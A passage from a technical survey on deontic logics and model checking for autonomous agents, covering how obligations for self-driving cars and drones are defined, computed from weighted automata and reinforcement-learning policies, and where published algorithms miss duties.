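- O_A X p → X O_A p. If A ought to ensure p at the next step, then at the next step it ought to ensure p.
- (O_A F p and not (A sees to it that F p) and X (A can ensure F p)) → X O_A F p. If A ought to ensure that p eventually happens, doesn't ensure it now and will still be able to at the next step, then it will still have the duty.

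The car that pulls out when it ought to be in its lane at the next step is a counterexample to the pattern with X. For the pattern with F, suppose an ambulance is behind A, and the designer values histories by how soon the ambulance reaches its patient.

| What A does | Does the ambulance pass A? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pulls into a lay-by now | yes | 10 |
| drives on until the ambulance turns off | no | 5 |
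| drives on, then stops on a narrow verge | yes | 3 |

Pulling in is the only optimal action at the start, so A ought to ensure that the ambulance eventually passes. A drives on instead. It could still let the ambulance pass by stopping on the verge, but driving on is now better, so A no longer has the duty. That seems right here, since the ambulance would lose time squeezing past. It would be wrong for a duty to report damage to lapse in this way, but the logic treats both cases alike.

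Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that A acts non-optimally in both counterexamples. The pattern with X holds if A acts optimally now, and they prove two more on the same assumption:

- If A ought to ensure F p, and p is false now on every open history, then at the next step it still ought to ensure F p.
- If A ought to ensure "p or X q" and sees to it that p is false, then at the next step it ought to ensure q.

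These theorems have limited use. An optimal action guarantees whatever A ought to ensure on every history the action leaves open. Only those histories remain one step later, so the inherited duty concerns something already inevitable, and A can't violate it. The theorems also never apply to an action that violates a duty, because no such action is optimal.

A designer usually wants something closer to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example of an ill relative, in which someone who ought to visit today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove a version of the "p or X q" pattern that covers non-optimal actions, but only for models that meet this condition: whenever A has ruled out p and can still ensure q at the next step, every optimal action at that step must guarantee q. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The designer has to choose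 values that make the late visit the best option left, and then check that they do.

Broersen and Brunel instead looked for a logic in which unmet duties persist. They changed a standard combination of temporal and deontic logic so that only ideal histories with the same past as the actual one count. Duties then carry over from any state in which the agent is not violating a duty about the present moment. If A has an hour to report damage and has not done so after twenty minutes, it has not violated any duty. The ideal histories that share its past all include a report in the next forty minutes, so the duty remains.

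When an agent violates a duty about the present, the standard drops to a lower level of ideality. After a crash, no history with A's past is ideal by the original standard, so the best of the remaining histories become the new standard. If A calls for help in all of them, it ought to call for help. Someone still has to specify the lower level, just as a designer using DAU has to rank one crash above another. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* investigates how to automate reasoning in logics of this kind, which people use to verify security policies.

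### Rules that repeat until something stops them

A rule is defeasible if it applies unless something overrides it. Several recent logics for such rules build on answer set programming, in which a user writes rules and a solver computes the sets of statements those rules support. Its default negation means "there is no evidence that p", which is weaker than "p is false" and so allows exceptions. For example, a user can write "A ought to stay put unless there is evidence that it may leave" without listing every reason for leaving.

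Soldà and colleagues add time and obligation to this framework. Their main device is a *repeater*, a special atom that produces a duty at each step and renews itself until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it. A maintenance duty produces a new punctual duty at every step. An achievement duty produces only one, either when the agent does what is required or when the deadline arrives, so that a program can count violations correctly.

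The designer can make the crash itself the stopping condition for the duty never to crash. The duty is still in force at the moment of impact, so the crash counts as one violation, and the duty then ends. Without a stopping condition, an absorbing crash state would produce another violation at every later step. A further rule can make the violation trigger a duty to call for help within a minute. Soldà and colleagues use the same construction for a fine that someone who breaks quarantine must pay by the end of the month. An achievement duty ends at its deadline, so a duty to report even after missing the deadline also needs its own rule.

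Their quarantine example also contains a conflict. Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before they test negative, but nobody may report a quarantine they are breaking. A person who delays the report until the last moment and has left quarantine by then is both obliged and forbidden to report.

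Standard deontic logic would reject that situation as contradictory. Soldà and colleagues allow it if the facts settle whether the person reports, in which case the person has violated one of the two duties. Likewise, once the robot is moving the vase, its duty to leave the vase alone and its duty to move it can both hold. If the facts don't settle what the agent does, the conflicting rules have no model. The logic can therefore describe a dilemma, but it doesn't determine which duty the agent should follow.

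Deciding whether a set of these rules has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the rules. The complexity falls to PSPACE, the same class as for LTL, if no rule draws a conclusion about an earlier step from a later one, rules have no "or" in their conclusions, and no statements support each other in a circle. A program can translate this fragment into LTL with only polynomial growth, and the fragment covers all the examples Soldà and colleagues give. Their logic covers one agent at a time.

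### Obligations as constraints

Gupta and colleagues also use answer set programming, but they represent an obligation as a constraint rather than a statement. The constraint discards every world in which the agent fails to comply, unless there is evidence of a condition that overrides it. For the driving puzzle, two worlds remain. In one, A neither crashes nor calls, and in the other A does both. Once the program contains the fact that A has crashed, the constraint against crashing no longer applies, and only the world with the call remains.

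The method handles exceptions in the same way. For example, Gupta and colleagues include a rule against eating with your fingers that lapses if somebody serves asparagus. The designer has to write the overriding condition into each constraint, because otherwise two conflicting obligations rule out every world. Dropping a constraint also leaves no record of the violation unless the designer names the step, as Gupta and colleagues do in one version of their program.

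The treatment of permission is less convincing. A permission to overtake becomes a constraint that discards any world in which it is explicitly false that A overtakes. A car that has permission to overtake but demonstrably stays behind the truck would therefore fail the test, although declining to use a permission breaks no rule. For programs without variables, such as those the driving puzzle needs, deciding whether an acceptable world exists is NP-complete. The method has no built-in representation of time, so the designer has to add steps and deadlines.

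### Choosing the lesser violation

Unlike these two methods, Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic weighs one violation against another. The designer writes conditional rules, and whenever a rule's condition is true, the logic detaches an unconditional duty. A duty to do something and a duty not to do it can both be true without contradiction. Each rule has a weight, and the agent picks the decision whose violated rules have the lowest total weight.

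In one example, a car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, with weight 1, and ought not to move right if a cyclist is there, with weight 2. When an emergency vehicle is approaching, the total weight of the violations is 1 if the car does not move right. If the car does move right, the total is 2 when a cyclist is there and 0 otherwise.

| Decision | Cyclist | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
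| move right | 2 | 0 |
| don't move right | 1 | 1 |

If the car can't tell whether there is a cyclist, it compares the worst case for each decision and doesn't move. Unlike dominance, this rule depends on the size of the numbers, but it still doesn't account for likelihood, so the car would hold up the ambulance however unlikely the cyclist was.

Engesser and Ciabattoni also rewrite both rules in terms of what the car believes. It ought to move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and ought not to if it can't rule one out. The rewritten rules never conflict. If the car's beliefs are also correct, even if incomplete, the best decision given those beliefs is the best one in fact. But when the lane is empty and the car isn't sure that it is, staying put no longer violates either rule, though it delays the ambulance as much as before.

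Weights make contrary-to-duty rules simple to handle. A crash without a call violates two rules and a crash with a call violates one, so calling is better whatever positive weights the designer chooses. But weights add up, so enough minor violations can outweigh a crash. To prevent that, she has to give the rule against crashing more weight than all the other rules combined.

Without the belief operators, reasoning in this logic reduces to ordinary propositional logic, because each duty concerns a single atomic statement, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. With beliefs included, Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that the problem is PSPACE-complete. When the rules' conditions refer only to the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs determine which rules exist and whether the agent has complied, finding the best decision reduces in polynomial time to weighted MaxSAT,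 the problem of meeting all the hard constraints while breaking the least total weight of soft ones. Mature solvers exist for weighted MaxSAT, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or tested how it scales. Their logic has no temporal operators, so a car that used it to decide at each step would need some other way to record that it has crashed and has a minute to call for help.

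## Checking whether a model has an obligation

The dominance ought is defined on a tree whose histories never end, so no program can store the tree. Engineers usually describe a controller as a finite-state machine. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) give an algorithm that takes such a machine, with a number on each transition, and decides whether an agent has a given obligation. Checkers for marked models can start from the designer's marks, but this algorithm must first work out which actions are best.

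### A weighted automaton

The input is a *stit automaton*, named after "seeing to it that". It is a transition system with finitely many states, in which each transition belongs to one of the agent's actions and has a real-valued weight. An action may have several transitions out of the same state, and the automaton doesn't determine which of them occurs. Two different actions cannot lead from one state to the same next state, so no history can belong to both.

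In the car example, "overtake" leads from start to either *crash* or *passed*. "Stay" leads to one of two copies of *following*, one for a road with B on it and one for an empty road. The model has two copies because a transition has only one weight and the two outcomes may differ in value. All four end states are absorbing.

An *accumulation function* turns the endless sequence of weights along a run into a single value for that history. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas discuss three:

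- The minimum is the smallest weight on the run. If each weight is the time to collision, the value of a run is its closest call.
- The discounted sum is w0 + γw1 + γ²w2 and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later weights count for less.
- The long-run average is the limit of the average weight as the run gets longer. No finite stretch of the run affects it.

A plain sum of the weights would not work. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas remark in their 2020 paper, if all the weights are positive, every run has infinite value, so every future counts as ideal.

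The best action can depend on the accumulation function, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the weights are seconds to collision. Agent A can squeeze through a gap, which gives a weight of 3 once and 9 at every step after that, or hold back, which gives 6 at every step.

| Accumulation function | Squeeze through | Hold back | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 3 | 6 | hold back |
| discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 9 | 10 | hold back |
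| discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 84 | 60 | squeeze through |
| long-run average | 9 | 6 | squeeze through |

A designer who wants duties to depend on near misses should avoid the long-run average, because a finite number of near misses doesn't change it.

The program can start from any state by treating it as the initial one. But if a car reaches that state after other events, its history also includes the earlier weights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that these weights don't change the car's duties under the discounted sum or the long-run average, because they never change the ranking of the remaining histories. Their proof does not cover the minimum, for which the claim is false. Suppose A has just come within one second of a collision and must choose between an action whose closest call will be 3 seconds and one whose closest call will be 6. A check that starts at this state finds that A ought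 to take the safer action. Over the whole history, however, both actions are worth 1, so both are optimal and A has no duty to take the safer one.

### From first actions to an answer

To test O_A p at the initial state, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. It lists the actions available there.
2. For each action, it builds a version of the automaton in which every run begins with that action. It deletes the other actions' opening transitions from a copy of the automaton. If a run later returns to the initial state, it continues in a second, complete copy, so the restriction applies only to the first choice.
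3. It computes the best and worst values of any run in each version.
4. It discards an action if some other action's worst value is greater than this action's best value.
5. For each remaining action, it uses an ordinary temporal model checker to test whether p holds on all runs that begin with that action. The answer is "yes" if p passes every test and "no" otherwise.

For car A, the designer can use the discounted sum, putting each history's value on its first transition and 0 on every loop. If staying is worth 4 or 5 and overtaking is worth 0 or 3, staying's worst value is greater than overtaking's best, so the program discards overtaking. It then finds that G not-crash holds on every run that begins with staying, and returns "yes". If a successful overtake is worth 8 instead, the program keeps both actions. It returns "no" because a run that begins with overtaking can reach the crash.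 Both answers agree with the definition.

The formula p can be temporal, or it can state that A does or doesn't deliberately see to something. To check "A deliberately sees to it that q", the program also tests whether q holds on all runs of the original automaton, because A can't deliberately ensure what is inevitable. More deeply nested formulas would require extending the algorithm. The same program can check whether A is permitted to do something by checking whether A is obligated not to do it and reversing the answer.

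The program's method for step 3 depends on the accumulation function. For the discounted sum, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat the automaton as an extreme case of a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which actions normally lead to next states with given probabilities. Value iteration, a standard method, finds the largest possible total, and applying it to the negated weights gives the smallest.

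When a run's value is its minimum weight, the 2020 paper took the best value to be the largest weight that any run can reach. This is wrong because squeezing through the gap reaches weights of 9 but has a value of only 3. The 2021 paper corrects the mistake by examining runs that go straight into one simple loop and stay there. There are finitely many of these, and they always include runs with the best and worst values.

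### What the check costs

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas bound the running time by a constant multiple of

2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|p|).

Here σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| is the number of states and transitions, c is the amount of computation needed to find an action's best and worst values, and |p| is the length of the formula. The exponential term, 2^|p|, comes from the temporal check in step 5. It is about 1,000 for a formula of length 10 and about a million for length 20. The formula for the duty never to crash is much shorter than that.

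The time c can also grow quickly, because a graph may contain exponentially many simple loops, and listing them all to find the highest minimum weight is slow. A faster method deletes every transition below some weight, tests whether an infinite run remains, and raises the weight until none does.

In practice, the size of the automaton is likely to matter more than the length of the formula. Apart from c, the bound is proportional to |T|, but a joint model of several cars needs a state for every combination of their states, so five cars with ten states each need 100,000. A designer who tests a next-step duty at every reachable state must also repeat the check for each one.

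### Two duties that the algorithm misses

The comparison in step 4 does not always match the definition of dominance. Suppose staying is still worth 4 if B comes and 5 if not, but overtaking is worth 0 if B comes and 4 if not. Staying is better in both circumstances, so it dominates by the definition, and A ought never to crash. The algorithm discards overtaking only if staying's worst value is *greater* than overtaking's best. Both are 4, so it does not discard overtaking, and it returns "no" because overtaking can lead to a crash.

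The cause is a mismatch between the algorithm and its proof. In the 2020 proof of correctness, one action counts as at least as good as another if its worst value is at least the other's best, which allows ties. The algorithm in both papers requires a strict inequality. A programmer can fix this by discarding an action when another action's worst value is greater than or equal to its best. The fix needs one exception for two actions that always yield the same single value, since they would otherwise eliminate each other.

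The repair doesn't help when staying is worth 4 if B comes and 9 if not, and overtaking is worth 0 if B comes and 8 if not. Staying is again better whether or not B comes, so under the definition A has a duty to stay. But the values for staying range from 4 to 9 and those for overtaking from 0 to 8. Because these ranges overlap, the algorithm keeps both actions and returns "no". In effect, it compares staying when B comes with overtaking when B doesn't, although A never has to choose between those outcomes.

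| Staying: B comes / doesn't | Overtaking: B comes / doesn't | O_A G not-crash by the definition | Answer from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 5 | 0 / 8 | false | no |
| 4 / 5 | 0 / 3 | true | yes |
| 4 / 5 | 0 / 4 | true | no |
| 4 / 9 | 0 / 8 | true | no |

For an unconditional duty, a designer can trust a "yes" from the algorithm but not always a "no". The algorithm discards an action only if all its outcomes are worth less than every outcome of some other action. Such an action is worse whatever B does, so the algorithm never discards an action that is optimal by the definition, though it may keep some that aren't. A "yes" means that all the remaining actions guarantee p, so the optimal ones do too. A "no" can be wrong because the remaining actions that fail to guarantee p may not be optimal.

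For permissions the error is the opposite, because the program reverses the answer. In the last two rows of the table, it would report that P_A F crash is true, although by the definition A's only optimal action excludes a crash. A designer who uses the tool to look for unwanted permissions may therefore get false alarms, and if she uses it to confirm a permission, it may confirm one that A doesn't have.

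### When B is only nondeterminism

The last row of the table is wrong because the automaton includes *crash* and *passed* as possible results of overtaking, but not the fact that B's choice decides between them. This makes B part of the environment rather than an agent. There is then only one circumstance, which contains every history, so dominance compares whole ranges. The algorithm's "no" is correct for this model, but the model omits what the designer knows about B's role.

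If the designer does not model B as an agent, A may lose duties but cannot gain any. The designer also cannot ask what B ought to do, or what A and B ought to do together.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a designer can represent several agents by combining their automata into a product, whose actions are combinations of one action from each agent, and then apply the same algorithm. This checks the obligations of the group, which may differ from those of each agent. In the original example, staying is worth 4 if B comes and 5 if not, while overtaking is worth 0 if B comes and 8 if not. The best combination is for A to overtake and B to stay away. This is safe, so the group has an obligation never to crash. A alone has no such obligation, because overtaking is optimal for A and can still lead to a crash.

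The product contains enough information to find A's own duty, because its actions record what B does. The program would have to group the combinations by A's part and compare A's actions separately for each choice of B. In the example with 4, 9, 0 and 8, it would compare 4 with 0 and 9 with 8, and discard overtaking. The number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of other agents, and five other cars with three actions each already have 243 combinations.

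When A has only two actions, we can conclude that A has a duty if A has it both given that B comes and given that B doesn't. The miners' puzzle shows that this inference fails with three actions. The rescuers ought to block a shaft given that the miners are in the left shaft, and also given that they are in the right one. But blocking neither shaft is undominated, so under dominance the rescuers have no unconditional duty to block one.

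### Conditional duties and finite horizons

The 2021 paper adds a version of the algorithm for conditional obligations, O_A(p / q). This version requires q to have a finite horizon, a number τ such that the first τ steps of any run determine whether q is true. For example, "B is in the lane at the next step" has a horizon of 1. "There is never a crash" usually has no finite horizon, because a run that has been safe for τ steps can still end in a crash.

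The program follows each first action through every possible sequence of τ steps and keeps the sequences, or fragments, on which q is true. It attaches a full copy of the automaton to the end of each fragment so that the run can continue freely. It finds the best and worst values for each fragment and combines them into one range for the action. It then discards dominated actions as before and checks p on all runs that begin with the remaining actions, including runs on which q is false.

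In the car example with the original values, each action has a single fragment once the condition fixes whether B comes. The program compares 4 with 0 if B comes and 5 with 8 if not, and it gives the same answers as the definition.

One line of the published algorithm appears to contain a misprint. It sets an action's worst value to the *largest* of its fragments' worst values, but the definition requires the smallest. Suppose that, given q, staying is always worth 5, while overtaking has one fragment worth 0 and another worth 8. The published line gives overtaking a worst value of 8, so the program would discard staying and conclude that A ought to overtake. Under the definition, overtaking's worst value is 0, and both actions remain. Implementations of the algorithm should correct this line, because the error can produce a false "yes".

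The conditional check also takes longer. The bound on its running time includes the factor σ^τ, which grows exponentially with the horizon τ. If a model takes ten steps per second, a condition about the next three seconds has a horizon of 30. With only two transitions out of each state, there can be about a billion fragments.

### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented both algorithms in Python, using the model checker nuXmv for the temporal checks, and tried them on a controller that Alain Girault had designed for automated highways. *Design of a Hybrid Controller for Autonomous Vehicles Driving on Automated Highways* describes it as a set of continuous control laws inside a finite automaton. The cars don't communicate. Each must avoid the car in front and be able to merge from an entry lane without a collision. If every car uses the controller, no collision can occur,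 and a car that can't merge safely gives up and stays off the highway.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built an automaton from it in which A moves through states for entering the highway, driving along it and leaving it. A separate program decides when A tries to enter or leave. If A gives up on entering, it moves to the absorbing state *doNotEnter*. The collision state is reachable from almost every other state, because another driver who doesn't use the controller may drive recklessly.

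They first checked three missions, which are ordinary temporal formulas:

- On some path, A eventually gets onto the highway.
- On some path, A reaches the exit within four steps.
- On some path, A never collides.

All three hold. They are weak requirements, since the path without a collision may depend entirely on other drivers.

The obligation never to collide, O_A G not-collision, fails in every state except *doNotEnter*, because in the other states none of A's actions rules out a history in which another car hits A. The obligation not to collide at the next step, O_A X not-collision, fails in the same states for the same reason.

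These results depend on an ambiguous detail of the model. The diagram's caption describes *collide* as an action that A can take from any state except *doNotEnter*, but according to the text, every action A takes may end in a collision. The results require the text's version, because if colliding were a separate action, A could rule out a collision at the next step by choosing a different action.

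Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also considered the conditional duty O_A(G not-collision / G not-collision), which says that given there is never a collision, A ought to ensure that there is never a collision. This duty fails in the same states, even though it sounds like a tautology. The condition limits which histories the program compares to find the best actions, but those actions must still guarantee safety on all their histories, and none does. The condition has no finite horizon in this automaton, so the published conditional algorithm doesn't cover it. The answer is still right, because if no action guarantees safety, the duty fails whichever actions are best.

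They then tested two permissions at *passEntry*, a state in which A may have to yield to merging traffic. Here "wait" means that A doesn't proceed until it has the right of way. The assertive permission allows A not to deliberately ensure that it waits. It is true only because A waits on every run from that state and therefore can't deliberately ensure this, so changing the weights would not make it false. The aggressive permission, P_A (A deliberately sees to it that it does not wait), is false because no action guarantees that A proceeds without the right of way. This kind of permission is also stronger than P_A F crash because it requires some optimal action to guarantee the outcome.

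### A second car and different weights

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas next changed the automaton. Car A can now merge civilly, after which it always yields to later traffic, or uncivilly, which lets it refuse to yield. They also modelled a second car, B, indirectly through the transitions. B normally avoids A, so they removed most transitions to the collision state. A collision now happens only if A refuses to yield and B drives with determined aggression.

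The three missions still hold, and the duty never to collide still fails at start. It holds trivially in many later states because no path from them leads to a collision. At *passEntry*, A can now prevent a collision at the next step by yielding, and whether it ought to do so depends on the weights.

| Formula at *passEntry* | Original automaton | Second car, yielding weighted heavily | Second car, refusing to yield also optimal |
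|---|---|---|---|
| O_A X not-collision | false | true | false |
| assertive permission | true, trivially | false | true |
| aggressive permission | false | false | true |

When yielding is the only optimal action, A has the next-step duty and neither permission. If the weights change so that refusing to yield is also optimal, A loses the duty and gains both permissions, even though A's and B's options are unchanged.

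The last column is less certain than the middle one. B is part of the automaton's nondeterminism, so the program compares whole ranges and may keep "refuse to yield" when comparing separately for each of B's choices would discard it. The designer can settle this by looking at the outcomes when B drives on. If some outcome of refusing is then worth more than some outcome of yielding, yielding doesn't dominate refusing.

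Changing the weights can also remove a permission that an agent needs. Suppose A is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. In the original automaton, A has permission to reach the exit within n steps whenever the exit is that close. In the modified one, the designer can weight civil cruising so heavily that every optimal action keeps A on the highway for at least one more step. After a civil merge, A may then lack permission to take an exit it could reach in time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position, because insisting on defensive driving has removed a permission the ambulance might need.

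### Interpreting a "no"

A "no" for O_A G not-crash means that at least one of the actions left after step 4 doesn't rule out a crash, not that A will crash. A "yes" doesn't mean that A is safe, either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) that an agent with an obligation pursues the required outcome *by acting optimally*, and the check doesn't establish that the agent acts optimally.

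To find out why the answer is "no", a designer can run the temporal check from step 5 on every available action, including those that step 4 discards. This takes little extra computation.

| What she finds | Reason for the "no" | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| No action guarantees p. | A lacks the ability. | The controller, the road or the duty itself |
| Some actions guarantee p, but an optimal one doesn't. | The values don't favour p enough. | The weights |
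| Every action that fails to guarantee p is dominated once she compares them for each choice of B. | The algorithm has missed a duty. | The comparison in step 4 |

In the original highway automaton, A has no duty never to collide because it is unable to guarantee that it never will. The designer could replace this duty with one for all the cars together, or with a duty to respond properly to danger. In the last column of the highway table, A is able to avoid a collision at the next step, but the weights make refusing to yield just as acceptable as yielding.

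Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare designing obligations to reward shaping, in which an engineer adjusts an agent's rewards to guide what it learns. As future work, they propose a program that adjusts the weights automatically until the model has a chosen obligation. Such a program could restore the next-step duty in the two-car automaton by making yielding the only optimal action. It would fail in the original automaton, because no choice of weights lets A stop another driver from hitting it.

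## Chance and learned policies

The models of car A so far show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Real actions sometimes fail, as when a car brakes on ice and skids or a gust pushes a drone off its route. If every action has some chance of ending in a crash, no action guarantees G not-crash, and the duty never to crash lapses everywhere, as it does in heavy traffic. The duty then has to become one of avoiding a crash with probability at least p, which a careful car can meet even if it crashes through bad luck.

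### Bounds on probability

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses such requirements by replacing "on all paths" with a bound on probability. The formula Pr(G not-crash) ≥ 0.99 is true at a state if a path starting there has at least a 0.99 probability of never reaching a crash. This probability depends on A's policy, the rule for choosing its action in each state. If the policy isn't fixed, a lower bound must hold for every policy A could follow.

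The designer also has to choose the period that a probability bound covers. If each trip carries a crash risk of one in 100,000, the chance of completing 100,000 trips without a crash is about 37%, and over an endless series of trips it is zero. A bound on the chance that something never happens therefore makes sense only for a single trip or a limited number of steps. PCTL can express such a bound with a time-limited version of U.

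### The expected ought

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced a successor to DAU in 2022, called Expected Act Utilitarianism. Below, p is a probability, and φ is whatever A ought to ensure. The logic keeps the tree of moments but picks the best actions in a new way:

1. Every history has a value and a probability.
2. The quality of an action is the average value of its histories, weighted by probability, on the assumption that A chooses as well as possible at every later moment.
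3. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher quality.
4. O_A φ is true if every optimal action guarantees φ.

Under the expected ought, an agent ought to take the action with the highest quality, meaning the highest expected value if the agent makes the best choices afterward. Suppose one action gives an even chance of 10 or 5, so its quality is 7.5. Another leads to a second choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble that yields 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 6.8, so the agent would take the certain 7, which gives the action leading to this choice a quality of 7. The agent ought to take the first action because its quality is higher.

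When φ is a bound on probability, it must refer to the probability that results from the action. If the designer evaluates the bound before A acts, it is already true or false, so a duty about it would be as empty as the earlier duties about present facts. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave this implicit in their definition, but their checking program handles it correctly by removing the other first actions before calculating the probability.

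### The price of a crash

Suppose B comes half the time, so staying behind the truck is worth 4.5 on average. If A overtakes, B usually brakes in time. Overtaking ends in a crash 1% of the time and is worth 8 otherwise.

| Value of a crash | Staying | Overtaking | What A ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.92 | overtake |
| −342 | 4.5 | 4.5 | only what both actions guarantee |
| −1000 | 4.5 | −2.08 | stay |

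Lowering the value of a crash from 0 to −1000 changed nothing under dominance, but here it reverses what A ought to do. The designer can also calculate how much risk each value allows. With a crash valued at 0, A ought to overtake whenever the risk is below about 44%. At −1000 the limit is about 0.35%, and at minus one million it is about one in 286,000. As long as a successful overtake is worth more than waiting, no finite value for a crash makes staying obligatory at every level of risk. Choosing that value therefore sets a tolerable risk, though this isn't obvious from the number in the reward function.

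The expected ought also avoids a weakness of dominance. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that a van hits A from behind while A waits. Under dominance, this chance is enough to cancel A's duty to stay. Under the expected ought, with a crash worth −1000, it lowers the average value of staying only from 4.5 to 4.49, so A still ought to stay. A then ought to ensure Pr(G not-crash) ≥ 0.99999, but has no duty to ensure G not-crash itself.

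These probabilities come from the designer's model, and A may have information that the model lacks. If a crash is worth −300, overtaking is worth 4.92, so A ought to overtake. But if A learns that B is coming, the risk of a crash doubles to 2%, overtaking is worth 1.84 and staying is worth 4, so A ought to stay. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think that duties based on an agent's beliefs should change when the agent learns something, and they call their logic a first step towards a theory of how this happens.

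### Best actions in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP) in which each state carries a reward. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The quality of action a in state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(t | s, a) · (R(t) + γ · max Q(t, b)).

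The sum runs over the possible next states t, R(t) is the reward for entering t, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions b available in t.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if a history's value is its discounted sum of rewards, an action's quality in the logic obeys the same equation as its value in reinforcement learning. The optimal actions in the logic are therefore exactly the ones a perfectly trained agent would choose. An engineer who writes a reward function also determines what the agent ought to do in this sense, even if she did not intend to specify obligations.

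The original formula multiplies the value of each history by its probability and adds up the results. This works if chance eventually stops playing a part, for instance because every run ends in an absorbing state. If chance continues forever, a single history can have probability zero, and the designer has to use the Bellman equation instead.

### From one action to a whole policy

The expected ought concerns only the next action, so the same difficulty as before arises when A can choose again at every step. Suppose staying is the best action each time. After staying once, A could still overtake later and crash with probability 0.01. The probability bound must hold whatever A does later, so O_A(Pr(G not-crash) ≥ 0.995) is false, even though A would never crash if it always stayed.

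*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore adds a strategic ought. Agent A strategically ought to ensure φ if φ is true when A follows an optimal policy throughout. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with random transitions but no choices. In the example, the optimal policy is to stay every time, so the chain contains no crash and the duty holds even when p = 1.

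The program for the expected ought tests each of the best first actions in turn, as the program for DAU does. But it picks those actions by expected value, which it computes by value iteration, and it checks φ with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

For the strategic ought, the program fixes the optimal policy and checks the resulting chain. In both cases it compares actions by a single number, so it avoids the overlapping ranges that made the DAU algorithm miss duties.

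Ties between optimal policies can still produce a wrong answer. Makarova and Abbas describe an agent as having an obligation if "the optimal policy" yields a chain that satisfies it, but there may be several optimal policies. If a crash is worth exactly −342, staying and overtaking are equally good, and A ought to ensure only that the probability of avoiding a crash is at least 0.99. A program that keeps only one of the two policies might keep "stay" and report an obligation to avoid a crash with probability 1. Value iteration produces approximate values, so a rounding error can have the same effect. One of Makarova and Abbas's test models has two optimal policies, which differ in one grid cell, but both reach the target with the same probability, so the tie doesn't cause an error there.

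A designer can check all optimal policies at once by deleting the non-optimal actions and using PRISM to compute the lowest probability that any remaining policy gives. This works with discounted rewards because every policy that uses only optimal actions is itself optimal. Testing each policy separately would take too long, since 20 states with two equally good actions each yield about a million policies. The designer also has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal.

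### Duties that nobody thought to test

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 paper describes a tool that searches for an agent's duties, so the designer doesn't have to guess which formulas to test. In their hypothetical example, the designer of a nurse robot confirms that it ought to help patients, then is surprised to find that it also ought to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4.

Listing every duty is useless because even short formulas can yield more than 100,000, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's tool instead learns which duties interest the designer. She first scores ten random duties from 0 to 100. The tool fits a statistical model to her scores, proposes another duty that it predicts she will find interesting, and updates the model after each new score. The model checker discards any formula that is not a duty of the agent.

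Four graduate students tried the tool on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. After 20 rounds, each scored a mixed list of ten duties the tool had selected and ten random ones, without knowing which were which. The selected duties averaged 66 points and the random ones 13. One student's results included a duty to reach a certain cell beside the start with probability at least 0.6. A chosen move succeeds 70% of the time on this grid, so the duty shows which way the agent prefers to set off.

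The pilot was small, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that the grid has no ethical content. The tool also tended to settle on one theme and repeat it. That is a drawback when the search is meant to turn up surprises, because a designer who gives unfamiliar formulas low scores may steer the tool away from the duty she most needs to see.

### The drone and the playground

A designer who finds that an agent lacks a duty she wants it to have can change its policy. *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) tests this on a simulated drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses one point in each of the other cells. It moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time, and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Its optimal policy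 takes the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground, where contamination would be especially harmful, so they require that it never enter the playground with probability at least 0.75, written Pr(G not-playground) ≥ 0.75. The path that meets this requirement is almost twice as long.

The method starts from the optimal policy and lets the drone randomise, so that each action in each state has an adjustable probability. A program calculates how small changes to these probabilities would affect the chance of avoiding the playground (the safety gradient) and the expected utility (the utility gradient). Abbas and colleagues compared following the average of the two gradients with alternating between them. When alternating, they followed the safety gradient until the drone met the requirement, then switched to the utility gradient, and repeated the cycle.

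| Policy | Expected utility | Probability of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Original optimum | 142 | below 0.75 |
| Average gradient | below 110 | almost 1 |
| Alternating gradients | almost 120 | close to 0.75 |

(The utilities are far above 10, presumably because the drone keeps collecting points at the hospital after it arrives.)

The alternating method recovers some utility by giving up safety beyond what is required. It also calculates only one gradient per step. Averaging doesn't guarantee that the drone will reach the threshold, although here the drone went well past it. But under the alternating method the probability oscillates around 0.75, so a designer has to save a policy that passed the check rather than take the last one.

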